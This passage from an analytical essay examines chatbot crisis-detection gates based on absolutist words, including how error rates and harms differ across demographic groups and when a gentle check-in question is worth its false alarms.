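### Who bears the errors

Groups of people who differ in how often they write absolutist words will experience the same gate differently, as the baselines for different languages suggest. Imagine two groups of 500,000 users with the same share of people in crisis and the same separation (d = 0.87). The second group normally scores 0.3 standard deviations higher. The company sets the threshold using data from the first:

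| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of those not in crisis | 5.0% (25,000 people) | 8.9% (44,600 people) |
| Flagged, of those in crisis | 22% (160 people) | 32% (240 people) |
| In crisis and missed | 590 | 510 |

Which group is worse off depends on how the assistant responds. If it asks a kind question, the first group is worse off because it gets less help. If it calls the police, the second group is, because it gets most of the unnecessary visits.

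A separate threshold for each group would correct this, but the company would need to know each person's group. Separate thresholds also wouldn't help if the words were a weaker sign of crisis in one group, as the pronoun "I" was a weaker sign of depression among Black Americans. With a d of 0.22 in that group, a gate with 5% false alarms would find 8% of people in crisis instead of 22%. To find 22%, it would have to flag 16% of those who weren't in crisis. No choice of thresholds could give both groups the same share of false alarms and the same share of missed crises.

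Nobody seems to have published error rates by ethnic group for crisis detectors in chatbots, so it isn't known whether the rates differ in practice. It is clearer that the same mistake can do more harm to some people than to others. MindSite News reports that in 12 of 13 large American cities with data on race, police used force disproportionately on Black people after calls about a mental health crisis. In Stockton, California, Black people were 13% of the population and almost a third of the cases. These figures compare cases with population, not with the number of calls, so part of the gap may reflect where police are sent. Either way, a detector with the same error rates for everyone would still put Black users in more danger if its alarms led to police visits.

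People who are depressed or anxious but not in crisis would also get more than their share of false alarms. On the English forums, a threshold that flagged 5% of control members would have flagged about 18% of depression forum members and 17% of anxiety forum members. Some would appreciate being asked how they were, but for others, who already have a therapist and a safety plan, the question would be an interruption.

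### The case for a soft gate

The most defensible gate is a soft one that only adds a gentle question to the assistant's usual answer. It doesn't restrict the user, store anything or alert anyone. If ignoring the question takes ten seconds, the 150 false alarms for each person in crisis it finds take up about 25 minutes in total. Most people would gladly give up ten seconds so that someone in crisis could be asked how they were.

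By the cost rule, this is a good argument for asking the question but a weaker one for the gate. If the question is worth more than 810 times the annoyance, the assistant should ask everyone. To justify the gate, the company would have to believe that the value is between 150 and 810 times the annoyance, and no study has measured it closely enough to show whether it is.

Even gentle responses can put users off if they sound scripted. *Beyond the Single Turn* describes a user who came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle redirections, because she had learned to recognise the stock phrases and felt that they spoiled the voice she relied on. A caring question that appears whenever someone types "always" could sound just as automatic. Assistants could reduce this problem by asking at most once a day or by explaining why they were asking, though an explanation such as "you used the word 'never'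 twice" isn't very reassuring.

The hardest test for the gate is finding people in crisis whom the assistant's own reading of the conversation missed. Suppose the assistant already recognises 70% of the 1,500 people in crisis and misses the other 450. If those 450 use absolutist words as often as the other people in crisis, the gate finds about 100 of them, with 500 false alarms for each. But the assistant may have missed them because they sounded calm. If they use absolutist words no more often than people who aren't in crisis, the gate finds about 22, with 2,200 false alarms for each, the same as picking users at random.

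Conversation content is a more promising basis for a soft gate. Sehgal and colleagues suggest pointing users to support only when they disclose more than is usual for them. In their data, people with higher depressive symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined, compared with 5.3% for the others. The effect size was 0.46, about twice that for absolutist words. The labels are unvalidated, and Sehgal and colleagues reject silent screening of private histories. But an assistant that noticed someone asking for support more than usual could at least explain to them why it was asking its question.
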